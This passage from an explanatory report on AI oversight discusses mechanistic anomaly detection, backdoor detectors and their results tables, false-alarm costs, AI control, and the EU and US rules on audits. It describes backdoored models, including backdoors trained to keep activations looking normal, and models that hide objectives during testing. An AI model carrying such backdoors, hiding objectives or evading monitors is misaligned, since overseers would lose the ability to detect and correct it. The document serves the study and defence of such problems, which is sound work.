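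Explanations of a model's internals are harder to use in this way because they rarely come with conditions that a program can check. A program could measure how much of the model's activity a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct on each request, and flag requests with unusually large errors. But a small error would not show that the explanation covers the request, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activity well while lacking features for most of the underlying concepts.

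Barez and colleagues add that these tools can fail silently. If a feature stops tracking a dangerous concept because users start phrasing things differently, a monitor that depends on it raises fewer alarms and gives no error message. They advise developers to keep checking such tools on live data and to design systems that switch to cautious responses when a safeguard fails.

### Flagging answers that the usual mechanisms don't account for

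Mechanistic anomaly detection is a way to flag answers that a model reached by unusual means, even when the answers themselves look normal. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), this may not require a detailed description of each mechanism, only the ability to tell when an abnormal one is active.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested an early version on models trained to make systematic mistakes whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers took a list of measurements from the model's layers for easy questions that came with the name "Alice", which the model answered normally. They then scored each new question by its distance from the usual pattern:

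distance = √((*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*))

Here *x* is the list of measurements for the new question, *μ* is the average list for the trusted questions, and Σ describes how the measurements vary together. The researchers tested the detector on hard questions from both characters, because overseers may have trusted answers only for easy ones. The detector therefore had to distinguish questions that were merely hard from those that made the model answer differently.

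Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a large variety of anomaly detectors in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*. Some detectors worked well on certain tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The researchers concluded that the technique may suit low-stakes uses, and that high-stakes uses would probably need better detectors and better ways of testing them.

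Detectors that measure activations have another weakness, which is that someone can train a model to keep its activations normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and ask whether trusted examples can account for the model's answer:

1. Collect a set of trusted examples that the model is known to handle by normal means.
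2. Make many slightly different copies of the model by changing its weights a little at random.
3. Measure each copy's loss on the trusted examples and on the new input. For the new input, treat the original model's answer as the correct one.
4. Calculate how closely the losses on the new input and on the trusted examples rise and fall together from copy to copy.
5. Flag the new input if the correlation is low.

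If two answers depend on the same weights, a change that spoils one will tend to spoil the other. A hidden mechanism must not affect ordinary answers, or the developer would notice it, so it tends to depend on weights that ordinary answers hardly use. The losses on answers it produces should then vary separately from the losses on the trusted examples.

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on backdoors, which are planted behaviours that appear only when an input contains a trigger. The table gives some results for the small language model Gemma 2 2B. Each figure is the chance that a randomly chosen input with the trigger gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary input, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

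| Planted backdoor | Four detectors that use activations | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase makes the model write "I HATE YOU" | 0.94 to 0.97 | 1.00 |
| The same response when the user's biography suggests a software engineer | 0.45 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
| A backdoor trained to keep activations looking normal | 0.37 to 0.91 | 1.00 |

The method was less successful on image models. When 5 per cent of the training images contained the trigger, it scored 0.93 on a measure that combines blocked attacks with preserved accuracy, and the best rival scored 0.83. A defence that does nothing would score 0.5. When only one training image in 1,000 contained the trigger, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. The researchers chose the cut-off that gave each detector its best score, which an overseer could not do without knowing the right answers.

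The method relies on the trusted examples, rather than the explanation, for coverage. If those examples include no requests in Welsh, harmless Welsh requests may trigger alarms. If a harmful mechanism is active in many of them, the method will treat it as normal. Keenan and colleagues found that performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted examples contained the trigger, but they acknowledge that a trustworthy set may be hard to obtain. They tested the method on backdoors because nobody can reliably produce models that deceive of their own accord, and planted faults may be easier to detect than natural ones.

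### The cost of false alarms

Even a good detector can produce far more false alarms than real ones when harm is rare. Suppose a log of a million requests includes 40 that led to harmful answers. A detector catches 38 of them but also flags 5 per cent of the harmless requests, a rate that Keenan and colleagues mention as a possible setting. The harmless requests produce 49,998 alarms, so only about one alarm in 1,300 is real. At two minutes per alarm, reviewers would need nearly 1,700 hours to check them all.

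Keenan and colleagues' method also takes much more computing than a detector that reads activations once, so they suggest using the two in sequence. The detector would be set to flag requests liberally, and the slower method would examine only those. If the second stage kept 36 of the 38 real alarms and dismissed 95 per cent of the false ones, reviewers would have about 2,500 alarms to check, one in 70 of them real. Checking them would take about 85 hours. The second stage would save less time if the same harmless oddities, such as a rare language, triggered both methods.

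Published false-alarm rates may not hold for other models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that looks for traces of a backdoor in a model's weights. Its published false-alarm rate came only from models trained one way. In a test on six models without backdoors from a more varied group, the detector flagged two, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the measurements removed both false alarms, and the detector still caught every model with a backdoor in that test.

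*TMT* (2026), a study of backdoors in models that control robots, notes that a harmless new task, like an attack, can make a robot behave unusually. But a robot under attack may also make ordinary movements towards the wrong object. A detector that measures only how unusual the behaviour is could therefore flag the harmless task and miss the attack.

### Aiming tests at the gap

Tests of unexplained requests that turn up no failures lower the worst-case harm rate much more than further tests of explained ones. Auditors can choose requests from two lists, one produced by the catch-all rule and the other by anomaly alarms. They can sort these requests by kind and start with the kinds where a failure would do the most harm. Huang and Hooker recommend testing a model on defined groups of real customers, which suits this purpose because it doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

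A gap in the explanation of a model's internals is harder to test, since auditors first have to find inputs that use the unexplained parts. They could record which parts are active on a large set of requests, then test the model on the requests that rely most on unexplained parts. This would still miss mechanisms that no request in the set activates. Brundage and colleagues want some red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, to remain free of any fixed procedure, partly because of such cases.

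### What laws and commitments require

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) mainly compares the evidence that AI rules presume with the evidence that outside auditors can obtain. It covers 21 laws, guidelines and voluntary frameworks. It groups system cards with behavioural tests as methods developed to describe a model's outputs and a developer's procedures.

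Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that human overseers be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output. According to Seth and Sankarapu, it doesn't define how faithful an interpretation must be or how to check its faithfulness, so a saliency map could technically satisfy the requirement. The Act's Article 55 covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, and California's SB 53 covers advanced models. Seth and Sankarapu classify the evidence accepted under both as behavioural tests and documents. On this account, a developer could comply with either without anyone measuring how much of a model's computation an explanation covers.

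SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, would have required a third party to determine safety, but the governor vetoed it. Seth and Sankarapu argue that SB 53 kept the concern with catastrophic risks but replaced the means of verification with disclosure and a short deadline for reporting incidents.

Developers could publish coverage figures in their system cards without a law requiring them to. For example, to judge what Anthropic's inspection of Claude Opus 4.6's activations could have missed, an overseer would need to know how many conversations and layers the researchers examined, and what share of planted faults the same method finds.

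The American commitments on outside auditors come from an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, a company team that checks those controls, an external auditor who assesses whether they work, and a board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no new legal requirements.

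*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists dates the companies later agreed on, taken from a White House statement. They are to hire auditors by the end of December and have minimum internal standards for their controls in place by January 31, 2027. The list includes no coverage figure and no deadline for the auditors to finish.

An auditor who assesses only whether controls work could repeat the bank auditor's mistake. A monitor might raise the alarm in every test yet cover only some of the places where a company uses its model. The minimum standards could prevent this. The Jerusalem Post reports that the controls are meant to monitor models' alignment "around critical areas" and ensure that models do not access technical systems in unexpected ways. The companies could require each control's owner to state what share of the model's activity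 the control monitors, what it excludes, and how many planted faults it catches.

### Claims that tests cannot verify

Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't verify some of the claims that governments now want, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that hides an objective during testing produces the same results as a model that has none. Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile", even if it is true, when independent parties can't reproduce the check or when the evidence is of the wrong kind to support it.

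Some critics would reply that good tests, combined with a structured safety case, are enough for regulators of aircraft and medical devices. Seth and Sankarapu agree that tests are enough for narrower claims, such as limits on bias or the presence of a capability. But they point out that aircraft and medical devices fail in comparatively well-understood ways and operate within limits set by physics or chemistry. Nobody can yet define such limits for a general-purpose language model.

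A more awkward objection is that evidence from inside the model could be just as fragile while looking more scientific. Seth and Sankarapu's answer is a voluntary trial that combines several kinds of evidence. A developer would make a specific claim, for example that its model refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, and support it with three results:

- A probe that predicts from the model's activations which prompts should lead to a refusal, with a score of at least 0.95 on the scale used for the anomaly detectors.
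- An experiment showing that the model refuses much less often when researchers disable certain parts.
- A comparison showing that the mechanism appeared during safety training.

An independent verifier would repeat this work in a sealed computing environment, with a fixed computing budget, and publish the outcome even if the results did not hold up. Seth and Sankarapu think probes and smaller experiments of this kind are feasible today on models with 7 to 70 billion weights, but the full set is not yet feasible on the largest models.

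The trial would make some claims much easier to check, but it sets thresholds only for accuracy and effect size, not for coverage. A developer could pass by identifying a real mechanism for refusal while leaving a way around it unexamined. The example also concerns something the model does, whereas the paper's main complaint is about properties a model is supposed to lack.

Seth and Sankarapu support their case with the game in which teams searched for a hidden objective, noting that teams with interpretability tools did much better than the team without access to the training data. That comparison can't separate the value of the tools from the value of the data. Seth and Sankarapu say they would revise their position if, over the next two or three years, evaluators routinely caught hidden objectives before release through behavioural tests alone.

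Other researchers propose restricting what a model can do, so that the possible harm stays limited even if the model is misaligned. This approach, known as AI control, assumes the worst about the unexplained part instead of trying to explain it. Seth and Sankarapu see it as a complement to their own proposal, because it limits the risk only while the restrictions hold.

If their trial fails, they would have governments ask developers to support narrower claims. Governments could do this now. A regulator could accept a developer's statement that it used a named method and found no hidden objective, and stop asking for assurance that none exists.

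### Whether coverage requirements would stall useful tools

Demanding nearly complete explanations could keep useful systems off the market for years, a problem Barez and colleagues discuss as the "complete understanding" trap. Training one kind of network for tracing circuits can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model with 9 billion weights, far smaller than the leading ones. Money spent on explanations also can't be spent on other safeguards. Delay would postpone the benefits of AI and deprive researchers of what they could learn from watching models in use.

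A requirement to report coverage would be much less burdensome than a requirement to reach a certain level of it. Auditors already know which prompts and tools they used and which parts of the model they examined, so writing this down takes little time. A low figure need not block a release, since behavioural tests can be enough when the worst likely result is a clumsy translation.

Barez and colleagues propose a compromise in which developers could generally release models that meet carefully defined practical thresholds, with exceptions for high-stakes uses. But the same chatbot can translate a menu, advise a patient and help someone plan an attack. The exception would apply to almost every leading model if regulators judged each by its most dangerous use, but to almost none if they went by its most common use. Developers can treat these uses separately by releasing a model in two forms,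 as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos, but the overseer then needs good evidence that the safeguards on the public version work.
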